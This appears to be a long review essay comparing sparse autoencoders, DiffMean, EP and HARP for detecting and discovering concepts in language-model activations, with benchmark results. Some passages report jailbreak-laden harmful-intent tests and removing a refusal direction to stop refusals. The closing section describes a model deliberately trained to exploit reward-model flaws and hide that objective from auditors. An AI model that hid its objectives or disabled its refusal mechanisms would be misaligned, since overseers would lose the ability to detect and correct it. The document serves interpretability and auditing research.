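Bag of words doesn't use activations, so its score should be the same at every layer if the texts were. It varies from 0.904 to 0.931, which suggests that each setting has its own concepts, drawn from the latents of that layer. Differences between the columns therefore reflect the difficulty of the concepts as well as the quality of the activations. EP's result comes from the setting where bag of words scores highest. The selected latent would be a stronger baseline at layer 10, where it scores 0.924.

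ReFT-r1 has the highest score in three of the four settings but drops to 0.869 in the fourth. DiffMean scores at least 0.92 in every setting and has the highest average of any method, 0.942. Its only training step is computing two means.

### When a shared dictionary pays

For one concept that someone can already label, DiffMean needs the fewest tokens of the methods that read activations. If each of the 144 training texts has 128 tokens, the language model has to process about 18,400 tokens, whether the researcher fits a direction or selects a dictionary entry. Using a dictionary also requires the tokens it takes to build one.

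| Method | Tokens for 1 concept | Tokens for 500 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 18,400 | 9.2 million |
| EP | 3.6 million | 12.8 million |
| Sparse autoencoder | 4 billion | 4 billion |

Building EP's dictionary takes fewer tokens per concept when the dictionary is used for more concepts. But with equal numbers of labels, EP always uses 3.6 million more tokens in total than DiffMean, and its accuracy is slightly lower.

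Building a dictionary could be worthwhile if selecting an entry takes fewer labels than fitting a direction. Suppose 20 labeled texts were enough to select a region, while DiffMean needed all 144. EP would then save 124 labels and about 15,900 tokens per concept, and after 228 concepts the tokens saved would equal those used to build its dictionary. An autoencoder trained on 4 billion tokens would need about 250,000 concepts to reach the same point, although a researcher who values labels more than computing time might accept that. Whether selection needs fewer labels has to be tested with small training sets, since AxBench gives every method all 144 texts.

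Someone who downloads a finished dictionary from Gemma Scope doesn't have to process the 4 billion tokens used to train it, and selecting a feature from it takes the same number of forward passes as DiffMean. DiffMean still detects concepts better on this benchmark, by 0.035 at layer 20.

Without labelled texts, a researcher can use either the paired latent, which scores 0.755, or prompting, which scores 0.921. Prompting is much more accurate, but it requires a separate judgement for every pair of text and concept. Checking a million texts for 500 concepts would take 500 million judgements, unless each prompt covered several concepts. A dictionary scores all 500 concepts in a single pass over the texts. 500 DiffMean directions would do the same, and using prompting to label the 144 texts that each direction needs would take 72,000 judgements.

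These results all depend on having a list of concepts. Discovery starts without one, so DiffMean has no labeled examples to average, and AxBench can't measure how good a dictionary's candidate concepts are.

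## Tests with few labels and tests of discovery

A dictionary might have an advantage when there are fewer labels than AxBench provides, because choosing a few latents leaves less to learn than fitting a weight for each of the thousands of numbers in an activation.

### Scarce, imbalanced and noisy labels

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and its Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,000 to 1 million latents. Each classifier used the activation at the last token of the text.

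To build the dictionary-based classifier, they ranked latents by the difference in average value between positive and negative texts, as SAEBench does. They then fitted a linear classifier to the top 16 or 128 latents instead of just the top one. They compared this with five standard classifiers that use the raw activation, including logistic regression (a linear classifier) and a small neural network.

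They then measured how much adding the dictionary would help a researcher who already has these five methods. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, once with the dictionary among the options and once without. When the labels were noisy or the test texts unfamiliar, the validation data would have been misleading, so they compared the dictionary directly with logistic regression.

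| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of labels | Nothing (up to 1,024 training texts) | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight fall in the average |
| Scarce labels | 2 to 1,024 training texts | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Imbalanced labels | 5% to 95% positive texts | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Noisy labels | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful gain at any noise level |
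| Unfamiliar test texts | Eight tasks with altered texts, such as translations | Often worse than logistic regression |

If a dictionary reduced the number of labels needed, adding it should have raised the scores at the smallest training sizes. However, this test could miss an advantage that exists only on some tasks, because validation scores based on a few labels are too noisy to identify those tasks reliably. With so few labels, latents are also more likely to match them by chance. The results are therefore evidence that autoencoders don't reduce the number of labels needed on average, but they may still do so on particular tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues did not test EP, which came later.

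The comparison also depends on which tokens a classifier can use. On 60 of the tasks, the researchers gave the dictionary the highest value of each latent over the whole text, while the competing methods still used only the last token. The dictionary then won on 19.6% of tasks, compared with 2.2% when it also used only the last token. Its share fell to 8.7% after they added a competitor that learns how much weight to give each token, so most of the apparent advantage had come from using more tokens. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the two lead researchers call their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

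In one of the altered tasks, a latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on their French translations. It was not active on the French phrase at all, which more English labels would not have revealed.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a larger test of detectors on unfamiliar text. They trained classifiers on 4,046 labelled prompts to recognise harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's refusals. Others had an added instruction that made them harmless, such as to count the words in the text. The test prompts used different jailbreaks and instructions from the training prompts.

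A linear classifier on the raw activations was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit the training prompts. About 20 latents together could, and they also worked on similar prompts but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat text closed about half the gap.

A shortage of labels can't easily explain this, since the linear classifier learned from the same prompts. Smith and colleagues also fitted a linear classifier to the autoencoder's reconstructions, and it did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one fitted to the original activations. The autoencoder had therefore lost information that the classifier needed. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or that it does but the autoencoder learned it badly.

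The latents helped check the data by revealing differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end of some prompts. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison. They note that this may have put the autoencoder at a disadvantage, because the linear classifier might otherwise have relied on the formatting. After these and similar results from other groups, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

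### Label information in EP regions

Rumbelow measured how well a linear classifier can predict the label of a SAEBench text using only the fraction of the text's tokens in each EP region. The classifier uses all 203 regions, so recording a token's region takes at most 7.7 bits, whereas the original activation has 2,304 numbers.

| Regions | Accuracy | Share of full-activation accuracy | Share of its improvement over guessing |
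|---|---|---|---|
| 203 | 0.786 | 82% | 62% |
| 1,193 | about 0.82 | 85% | 69% |
| 5,129 | about 0.85 | 89% | 77% |
| 20,295 | about 0.87 | 90.5% | 80% |
| None (full activation) | 0.959 | 100% | 100% |

The last column is based on a guessing accuracy of 0.5. It is a fairer measure of the information retained, because a classifier that learned nothing would still reach 52% of the full-activation accuracy.

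In the earlier scores, a single region predicted the labels about as well as a single coordinate of the raw activation. But with five entries each, the dictionary of 203 regions had an accuracy of 0.708 and the raw activation had 0.780. The regions seem to capture a text's most prominent property fairly well but lose much of the information that additional coordinates would provide.

These scores don't show whether EP reduces the number of labels needed, because Rumbelow did not vary the number of training texts. The finest dictionary could need more labels than the raw activations, since its list has almost nine times as many entries.

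### The case for discovery

The results on harmful intent and on the 113 tasks all concern concepts that someone had already named, and Peng and colleagues expect autoencoders to do badly on such concepts. They argue that a classifier can be trained directly on the original activation, and an autoencoder's latents can't contain more information about a concept than that activation does. This explains why autoencoders don't outperform the original activations when labels are plentiful. The argument is less convincing when labels are scarce, because discarding irrelevant information can make a classifier easier to train.

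In discovery, there are no labels to train a classifier on, but a dictionary gives researchers a list of candidate concepts short enough to search. Peng and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on how a language model writes rhyming couplets. A latent for "rabbit" was active after the model had written a first line ending in "grab it" and before it began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and experiments that changed the activations confirmed it.

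Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. Suppose a latent responds to headlines about surprise but misses a third of them. It is a poor detector, but discovery only requires it to suggest the idea. A language model can then label every headline for surprise, and the researchers can test the idea on those labels without using the latent again.

This check catches false discoveries but not missed ones. If no latent in the dictionary responds to the concept that matters, the procedure will not show that it is missing. Discovery therefore still depends on the amount and variety of text used to build the dictionary, even though individual latents need not be accurate.

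### Generating hypotheses about an outcome

Movva and colleagues (2025) tested this use of autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. The same five researchers later wrote the position paper, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. Their method starts with texts that have a known outcome, such as headlines and the number of clicks each received. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the method in three steps.

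1. An autoencoder turns a single vector for each text into a list of latent values.
2. A statistical model, such as a regression that sets most weights to zero, selects the latents that best predict the outcome.
3. A language model names each selected latent by the procedure described earlier.

Two of the results appear in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Headlines that mention surprise or shock got more engagement, and restaurant reviews that mention food safety had lower ratings. According to Peng and colleagues, the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic models or counts of short phrases. It also outperformed the same procedure without the autoencoder, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

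Nobody has to label the concepts in advance, but every text needs an outcome. These outcomes may already exist, because websites record clicks and reviewers give ratings. There must be enough data to choose latents on some texts and test them on others, since latents chosen for predicting an outcome will usually seem to predict it in the texts used to choose them.

Alternatively, a study can test every latent. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) does this with an autoencoder trained on an outside corpus, so the hypotheses exist before the researcher looks at the sample. Testing many hypotheses requires a stricter threshold, and with 16,384 latents a standard correction lowers it from the usual 5% to 0.0003%. To detect an effect of a given size with 80% probability, a study then needs about four times as many texts as it would for one hypothesis. The number of texts needed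 therefore grows much more slowly than the number of latents.

### HARP: discovery without a trained dictionary

Even if autoencoders suit discovery better than detection, another method might discover concepts with less data. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) presents HARP (Hypothesis-driven Agentic Retrieval and Probing), in which a language model agent searches stored activations instead of a dictionary. The database for each layer holds 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents in the Pile, along with the text around each activation's token. To explain an activation, the agent works in a loop.

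1. It retrieves the stored activations most similar to the target, about ten at a time, and reads the text around them.
2. It looks for a theme that they share, such as music.
3. It computes a direction for the theme, by subtracting the mean of activations without the theme from the mean of those with it.
4. It removes that direction from the target and searches again. If the theme no longer appears in the results, it accepts the concept and looks for the next one.

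Suppose the target is (3, 2), and the database contains (4, 0) and (3, 0) from texts about music and (0, 2) from a text about tax. The dot products with the target are 12, 9 and 4, so the two music activations come first. Their shared direction is (1, 0), and removing it from the target leaves (0, 2). In the next search the dot products are 0, 0 and 4, so the agent finds tax.

If a theme remains after the agent removes one direction, the theme may take up several dimensions. The agent can then collect 15 to 25 activations with that theme and remove the three to five directions in which they vary most.

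Balasubramanian and Feizi tested HARP on 200 summaries of bills from the US Congress and 200 Wikipedia passages, each with a human-written list of concepts. They compared it with a Gemma Scope autoencoder and an activation oracle, which is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Each method named five concepts from the average of a passage's activations in Gemma-2-9B, without access to the passage itself. Another language model then judged how important each named concept was and how well the five together covered the passage. It scored them once against the passage and once against the human list.

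HARP had the highest scores on both datasets and both measures. Balasubramanian and Feizi report coverage gains of 1.9 and 1.6 times, presumably over the autoencoder and the oracle respectively. Near-duplicates made up 24% of the concepts the oracle could have repeated on the bills and 31% on Wikipedia, compared with below about 10% for the other two methods.

HARP needs no training, but it has to store its 26 million activations, which takes about 190 gigabytes for one layer. A Gemma Scope dictionary is trained on 4 billion or more, at least 150 times as many, while EP used fewer than HARP for its finest dictionary. The database initially had so few legal texts that nothing near a bill's activation matched the bill's subject. Adding a small set of legal documents fixed this without retraining.

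That addition makes the comparison on bills less even, since only HARP received extra text for the test's domain. The Wikipedia result doesn't have this problem. On both datasets, HARP's instructions gave examples of suitable concepts, such as "Law and Crime" and "Education", which may have helped it match the human lists. The autoencoder also had to process activations averaged over whole passages, although it was trained on activations of single tokens.

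The test also does not show that HARP would beat the method of Movva and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on the texts they were studying and used an outcome to select latents. HARP runs its agent separately for each activation, for up to 25 steps, so applying it to a million headlines would take a lot of compute, whereas a dictionary can process them all in one pass.

HARP can also detect a concept that someone has named. The agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, and takes the difference between their mean activations. This is DiffMean with examples written by a language model, and it doesn't use the database. On ten AxBench concepts, it needed no human labels.

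| Method | AUROC, all negatives | AUROC, hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| Autoencoder, paired latent | 0.704 | 0.693 |

The hard negatives, only about five per concept, are texts on a related topic that don't contain the concept itself, such as code that handles data but never mentions the JSON format. HARP's lead over the oracle on hard negatives is probably real, since its standard error is roughly 0.04 by the approximation used earlier for AxBench. The 0.015 lead on all negatives is smaller than its standard error. The paired latent is a weak baseline, because selecting latents with labels raised scores so much on the full benchmark.

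### Why discovery is harder to score

A detection test has a right answer for every text. A discovery test can check whether each concept a method returns is present, but counting the concepts the method missed requires a complete list, which exists only for synthetic data. Lists that people compile by reading the text are a substitute, but they may leave out something that the model represents, such as a plan for the next line, and include something that it doesn't.

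The scoring rules also affect the result. Balasubramanian and Feizi told the judge to give low marks to generic concepts. For a bill about labelling trans fats in food, "legal language" would get 1 out of 5 for importance and "trans fat labelling" would get at least 4, although both descriptions are true. This rule makes sense for finding out what a passage is about, but it lowers the scores of dictionaries whose latents have broad descriptions. A researcher trying to explain the model's style might need a latent for legal language.

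High scores on such a test also don't show that a method finds anything beyond the content of the text, since anyone could get the same concepts by reading the passage. Balasubramanian and Feizi themselves call for benchmarks that a method can't pass just by retrieving stored text.

Tests against an outcome don't need a complete list, but a concept can predict the outcome only because of a quirk in the dataset. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a latent for punctuation distinguished ChatGPT's texts from human texts with an AUROC of 0.82. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and human texts more often ended in a space. The researchers could have found this without an autoencoder, because their logistic regression classifier also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

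### How many examples it takes to name an entry

The number of examples needed to name a latent depends on which mistakes the description must avoid. Suppose a description fits every text in a random sample of those that activate the latent. With ten texts in the sample, the description could still be wrong for up to about 26% of all the texts that activate the latent, at 95% confidence. With 100 texts, the limit is about 3%. Many naming procedures instead use the texts that activate the latent most strongly. These limits don't apply to such samples, because the latent's weaker activity may have a different meaning.

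*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that proposes a description of an autoencoder latent and tests it on texts the agent writes. By default it writes 24, including difficult cases as well as plain positives and negatives. The agent runs them through the model and the autoencoder, and revises the description if the description predicts the latent's activity with less than 80% accuracy. With 24 texts, a description that is right 70% of the time has an 11% chance of passing. If the agent tries three such descriptions, each on new texts, the chance that at least one passes is about 30%. A description that is right 85% of the time has a 29% chance of failing.

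The variety of examples can matter more than their number. One French sentence would show whether the "living room" latent responds to the idea or to the English phrase, which a thousand English sentences would not. The examples can also lead the language model that reads them to write a wrong description. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Some latents may not have a good short description. One hypothesis about differences between chatbots' replies, in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), lists seven kinds of punctuation mark and several places where they can occur.

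Checking what a latent misses takes more examples than checking what it responds to, because it requires searching texts that don't activate the latent. If a concept occurs in one text in a thousand, a language model has to read about 10,000 random texts to find ten that contain it.

One reason to select latents before naming them, as Movva and colleagues do, is that fewer descriptions need checking. With 200 examples per latent, checking 20 selected latents takes 4,000 judgements, instead of the millions that Paulo and Belrose's procedure requires for a whole dictionary.

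## Rare concepts and the choice of training text

Researchers who inspected trained autoencoders found that most of the concepts without a latent were rare. Several experiments suggest that changing the training text can produce the missing latents more efficiently than adding more text.

### Concept frequency and dictionary size

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made the first measurement on a large model of how a concept's frequency relates to dictionary size. They trained three ReLU autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. To look for a concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents most active on the last token, and had Claude describe them. A person then judged whether any description was specific to the concept. Claude could list every London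 borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

They repeated the search with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind, and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the autoencoders' training text. Common concepts almost always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/n, where n is the number of live latents. The table gives 1/n for the three dictionaries.

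| Latents | Dead | Live (n) | 1/n | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | one in 1.0 million tokens | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | one in 2.7 million tokens | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | one in 12 million tokens | 11 |

By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues add that if a latent takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of latents. The compute needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, so finding a concept a tenth as common would take about a hundred times as much training compute and ten times as many forward passes through the language model.

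The rule is only approximate, partly because a text can name an element once and then discuss it for pages, so the concept may be present on many more tokens than the count suggests. It is also uncertain whether a latent stands for a particular concept. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming latents after their strongest examples, since the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. A dictionary can also represent a concept without a dedicated latent. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

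Later work supports the general pattern but suggests that frequency is less decisive. The theorem by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also predicts that a dictionary recovers common concepts first. But in Vafaii and colleagues' synthetic tests, changes to the training procedure greatly improved the detection of rare features without more samples or latents. Better training also leaves fewer latents dead. If only 7% of the latents in the largest Claude dictionary had been dead, as in Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder, 31 million would have been live. Under the rule, a concept that appears about once in 31 million tokens would then have had an even chance of being found. However, the extra live latents might have split common concepts further instead.

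Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether what mattered was a concept's frequency in their autoencoders' training text or in Claude's. The two texts were very similar, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. Separating the two effects requires keeping the model fixed and changing the autoencoder's text.

### Why more text may not help

Each of Gemma Scope's narrowest dictionaries was trained on 4 billion tokens, in which a concept that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about 4,000 times. But if the rule from Claude holds for Gemma, a dictionary of 16,384 latents has only an even chance of including a concept that occurs about once in 16,000 tokens, and a lower chance of including a rarer one. Doubling the text would provide about 4,000 more examples of the one-in-a-million concept but would not increase the number of latents.

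Competition between latents makes this worse. Suppose a ring-shaped concept, like the months, occurs on 1% of tokens, and 32 latents already divide the ring between them, with one active at a time. If the ring has radius 1, a 33rd latent reduces the mean squared error on those tokens by about 0.0002, or 0.000002 averaged over all tokens. A first latent for a rare concept of strength 1 reduces the average error by at most the concept's frequency. The 33rd latent therefore reduces the error more than a first latent for any concept rarer than about one token in 500,000. Both figures are averages per token, so training on more text of the same kind doesn't change the comparison.

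The largest Claude dictionary seems to show the same competition, with 11 latents for San Francisco and none for about 40% of London's boroughs. Widening a dictionary also adds new concepts. For example, the two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, and Templeton and colleagues found nothing similar among the nearby latents of the smallest. But widening a dictionary without adding text leaves each latent with fewer examples. Templeton and colleagues found that as the compute budget grows, the number of latents and the number of training steps should both increase to get the lowest loss, with the number of latents increasing somewhat faster.

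EP has no fixed number of entries, so common concepts can't use them all up, but it can still stop before a rare concept occurs. Rumbelow allows for building the dictionary from a domain of interest instead of general text. Researchers have tested the same choice in more detail for autoencoders.

### Chat text and the refusal direction

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two ReLU autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. One was trained on documents from the Pile, formatted as user messages, and the other on real conversations with chatbots.

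The researchers tested whether each dictionary could represent the model's refusal direction, the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They computed this direction from 64 pairs of instructions. They then ranked each dictionary's latents by how differently they responded to the two kinds of instruction, and fitted a weighted sum of the highest-ranked ones to the direction. The Pile dictionary needed more than 32 latents to fit the direction better than a single latent from the chat dictionary did.

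The ordinary quality scores barely reflected this. On chat text, the chat dictionary explained 81% of the variance and the Pile dictionary explained 75%. Their reconstruction scores differed by only about one percentage point.

In the Pile dictionary, the latent most similar to the refusal direction tended to be active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", whereas the chat dictionary had one that was active at the end of harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful text is fairly common in the Pile but harmful instructions are rare, so a latent for them would do little to help an autoencoder, though they did not count the instructions. They also removed each latent's direction from the model's activations while it responded to 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction prevented refusals more effectively than removing the Pile latent's, and slightly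 more effectively than removing the refusal direction.

An autoencoder trained on only the users' side of the conversations also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile autoencoder did, with a quarter of the tokens (about 100 million) but from more relevant text. Because the language model was the same, the comparison also shows that the autoencoder's own training text matters, which the Claude results couldn't establish. Even an autoencoder trained on chat text using activations from the base model, which had not yet had chat training, reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the Pile using the chat model's activations.

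The study trained one autoencoder per combination of text and model. Paulo and Belrose found that the random starting weights alone can change most of a dictionary, so a rerun might produce a less convenient refusal latent. But the difference between 32 latents and one is large enough that random variation seems unlikely to explain all of it. Smith and colleagues found a more serious limit on what chat text can do. In their test of harmful intent, a linear classifier still did better than autoencoders that had been trained further on chat text.

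Training text can probably also be too narrow. In the comments on the refusal study, someone asked about training an autoencoder only on refusals, and the reply was a guess that it would split the few available concepts into inconveniently specific latents.

### Retrieving text about a rare subject

Someone interested in a rare subject may have only a few examples of it. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, used such examples to find similar text in a large collection, then continued training an existing autoencoder on that text. They started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The autoencoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on activations from the first Gemma 2B model. They trained it for another 1,000 steps, which would have used only about 4 million of the retrieved tokens at the stated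 batch size of 4,096.

For comparison, they continued training the same autoencoder on OpenWebText as a whole. At the same sparsity, the version trained on retrieved text damaged the language model's predictions less, on physics papers and on physics questions in another format. Its latents also promoted more of the rare words in physics papers. This is indirect evidence that it learned rarer concepts, since a latent can make a word more likely without detecting the corresponding concept.

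The original autoencoder had also been trained on OpenWebText, the source of the retrieved physics text, so the improvement came from giving that text more weight. Training repeatedly on the 9,200 starting tokens was less successful. It improved the results on physics papers but worsened them on the questions, which suggests that the autoencoder was learning the format of the papers.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried changing the loss so that badly reconstructed tokens count for more. If L_i is the loss on token i in a batch of N, they minimise

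(1/t) log((1/N) Σ exp(t L_i))

When t is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. With t = 1 and two tokens whose losses are 1 and 3, it is 2.43 instead of 2, and the second token has about 7.4 times as much influence on the update. With a very large t, the token with the highest loss in the batch has almost all the influence. On the physics text, a large t led to latents for more of the rare words and to descriptions that better predicted when latents were active. Retrieval alone had not improved the descriptions. The latents also became broader, which makes them less suitable for precise interventions. A token can have a high loss for reasons unrelated to any useful concept, so the method may also produce latents that don't represent useful concepts.

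A second experiment used a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it had learned to rely on gender. The researchers tried to correct this by removing latents related to gender. With the original dictionaries, trained on 2 billion tokens, this raised accuracy on the worst-classified group (such as male nurses) from 24.4% to 76.0%. Accuracy reached 88.5% when the dictionaries were trained further on 8 million tokens retrieved from the Pile, with five biographies as the query.

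That is a large gain from 0.4% as many additional tokens. But when the researchers also retrained the classifier after removing the latents, the two sets of dictionaries reached 89.0% and 89.5%, so most of the advantage disappeared. Choosing which latents to remove also required labelled biographies with both combinations of gender and profession. Gender is not a rare concept in web text, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of relevant text than for the discovery of rare concepts.

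### Dictionaries for one domain

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders from scratch on layer 20 activations from two Gemma 2 models, using 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On medical text, their dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same width, which were trained on roughly 80 to 330 times as many tokens.

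Part of this advantage may come from the narrowness of the text. The researchers put all the questions into a uniform format, partly so that the autoencoder wouldn't use latents on differences in layout. An autoencoder trained on that format should reconstruct it better even if it has learned no more about medicine. The training also used almost all of the dataset's 50 million tokens, which left little for a separate test.

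There is some evidence that the medical dictionaries learned more medical concepts than Gemma Scope's did. A linear function of the original activation predicted less of the medical dictionaries' error, which suggests that they missed fewer concepts represented as directions. The study's examples of their latents include ones for infectious mononucleosis and hair cells in the ear, while its Gemma Scope examples include ones for "often" and the articles "a" and "an". But these are only examples, and a count of medical concepts in each dictionary would be better evidence.

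A dictionary trained on medical text may be of little use on other text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) keep an existing dictionary unchanged and train a small second autoencoder on its errors. If the activation is (2, 1) and the first autoencoder returns (2, 0), the second learns to produce (0, 1), and adding the two outputs gives the original activation. This is similar to the auxiliary loss for dead latents, except that the errors come only from the chosen domain.

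The second autoencoder had 1,024 latents, with about five active per token. It was trained on a billion tokens for each domain. On Qwen2.5 7B, the variance explained rose from 57% to 72% on chemistry, from 46% to 73% on Russian, and from 69% to 77% on United Nations debates. For an existing dictionary on Llama 3.1 8B, the gain on Russian was much smaller, from 66% to 71%. The next table compares ways of adapting the Qwen dictionary to the debates.

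| Method | Variance explained, general text | Variance explained, UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| Second autoencoder trained on the errors | 71.9% | 77.4% |
| 1,024 new latents added to the original | 71.6% | 77.4% |
| Further training of the whole dictionary | 51.5% | 85.0% |

Training on the errors was hardly better than adding new latents directly, although it used slightly fewer active latents. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the domain text and the extra latents. Training the whole dictionary further gave the best result on the debates but made results on general text much worse, so it suits someone who needs only one domain.

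Boosting reduces the number of latents needed, not the number of tokens. Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens for 1,024 latents, or about 977,000 per latent, which is four times as many as Gemma Scope used at its narrowest width. They used the same billion tokens for the competing methods and did not test whether fewer would be enough. They also measured reconstruction rather than the detection of named concepts.

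### Text written by the model

Researchers often can't match an autoencoder's training text to the language model's, because many developers don't disclose their training data. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) generated the text with the language model itself, starting from only the token that marks the beginning of a document. They trained TopK autoencoders on about 100 million tokens per model (150 million for the largest) and compared them with autoencoders trained on instruction datasets or web text.

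They measured how many latents two runs shared when only the random starting weights differed, comparing decoder vectors with the usual threshold of 0.7. On Pythia 2.8B, the runs shared 29% of their latents when trained on the model's own text and 13% to 22% when trained on instruction data. On Pythia 1.4B, they shared 71% when trained on the model's own text or on either of two of the three instruction datasets. On all five models tested, runs shared fewer latents when trained on the model's own text than when trained on the better of two web datasets.

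The model's own text did better on another measure. Cho and colleagues call a latent "fake" if it is active on more than 10% of random token sequences, and training on the model's own text produced fewer fake latents than training on web text in five of seven models. On these results overall, the model's own text is a reasonable substitute when suitable web text is unavailable, but not a clear improvement on it.

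Generating text with the model also doesn't make rare concepts more frequent. If a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, a concept found once in 10 million tokens will occur about ten times in 100 million tokens of generated text. Gemma 2B generated 121 million tokens without using about 6.6% of its vocabulary. Prompting the model to write about a particular subject would make related concepts more frequent, but someone would have to choose the subject.

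### How much a chosen domain can save

If a concept occurs once in 10 million tokens of web text but once in 10,000 tokens of text from a particular domain, collecting the same number of examples takes 1,000 times fewer tokens from the domain. The second row uses the formula for the chance of seeing a concept at least once, and the last row assumes that the rule from Claude also applies to autoencoders trained on the domain.

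| | Web text | Chosen domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, on average | 10 billion tokens | 10 million tokens |
| 95% chance of at least one example | 30 million tokens | 30,000 tokens |
| Even chance of a latent for the concept | 10 million live latents | 10,000 live latents |

In this example, the domain text can make up at most a thousandth of the web text, because otherwise the concept would be more common on the web than it is. Collecting 10 million tokens of domain text from the web therefore requires searching at least 10 billion. But a keyword or similarity search takes much less compute than running a large language model over all that text, so most of the saving remains.

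Adding a little domain text to the general text can also help. If 1% of the training tokens come from the domain and the rest from the web, the concept occurs about once in 910,000 tokens, 11 times as often as in web text alone. According to Kissane and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic had earlier added synthetic text about biological weapons, and the autoencoder learned more latents on that subject. Choosing activations that are far apart, as in the experiment with varied training budgets, also changes the mixture and doesn't require naming a domain, but it favours unusual activations of every kind.

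All the targeted methods require someone to suspect the right domain first. Kissane and colleagues already knew the refusal direction, and O'Neill and colleagues chose medicine in advance. Muhamed and colleagues needed starting examples, and they list as a limitation that their method depends on the quality of those examples. These methods can reveal concepts that nobody specified within a suspected domain, but they offer little help in finding concepts outside it.

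An auditor with ten candidate domains could take 10 million tokens from each, for a total of 100 million, a hundredth of what they would need from web text. With 1,000 equally plausible domains, the same approach would take 10 billion tokens, as many as web text would require.

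## Audits of models

In an alignment audit, an auditor looks for aims, knowledge or habits in a model that its developer hasn't disclosed or hasn't noticed. For instance, a chatbot might favour one country's interests in policy discussions, or deny having information about the user that it does have. The auditor starts without a list of possibilities to check, so the audit begins as discovery. Once the auditor suspects something specific, checking for it is a detection task.

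The amount of data a method needs matters more in an audit than in most research. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and a dictionary built on one checkpoint may fit the next badly. The behaviour an auditor is looking for may also be so rare that most of the text they collect contains no sign of it. Outside auditors generally get only a model's outputs before its release, according to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), so they may have no activations to work with.

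Nobody knows every hidden habit of a real model, so researchers test auditing methods on models in which they have planted one.

### A hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned from synthetic documents about 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for replies that end with a film recommendation. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

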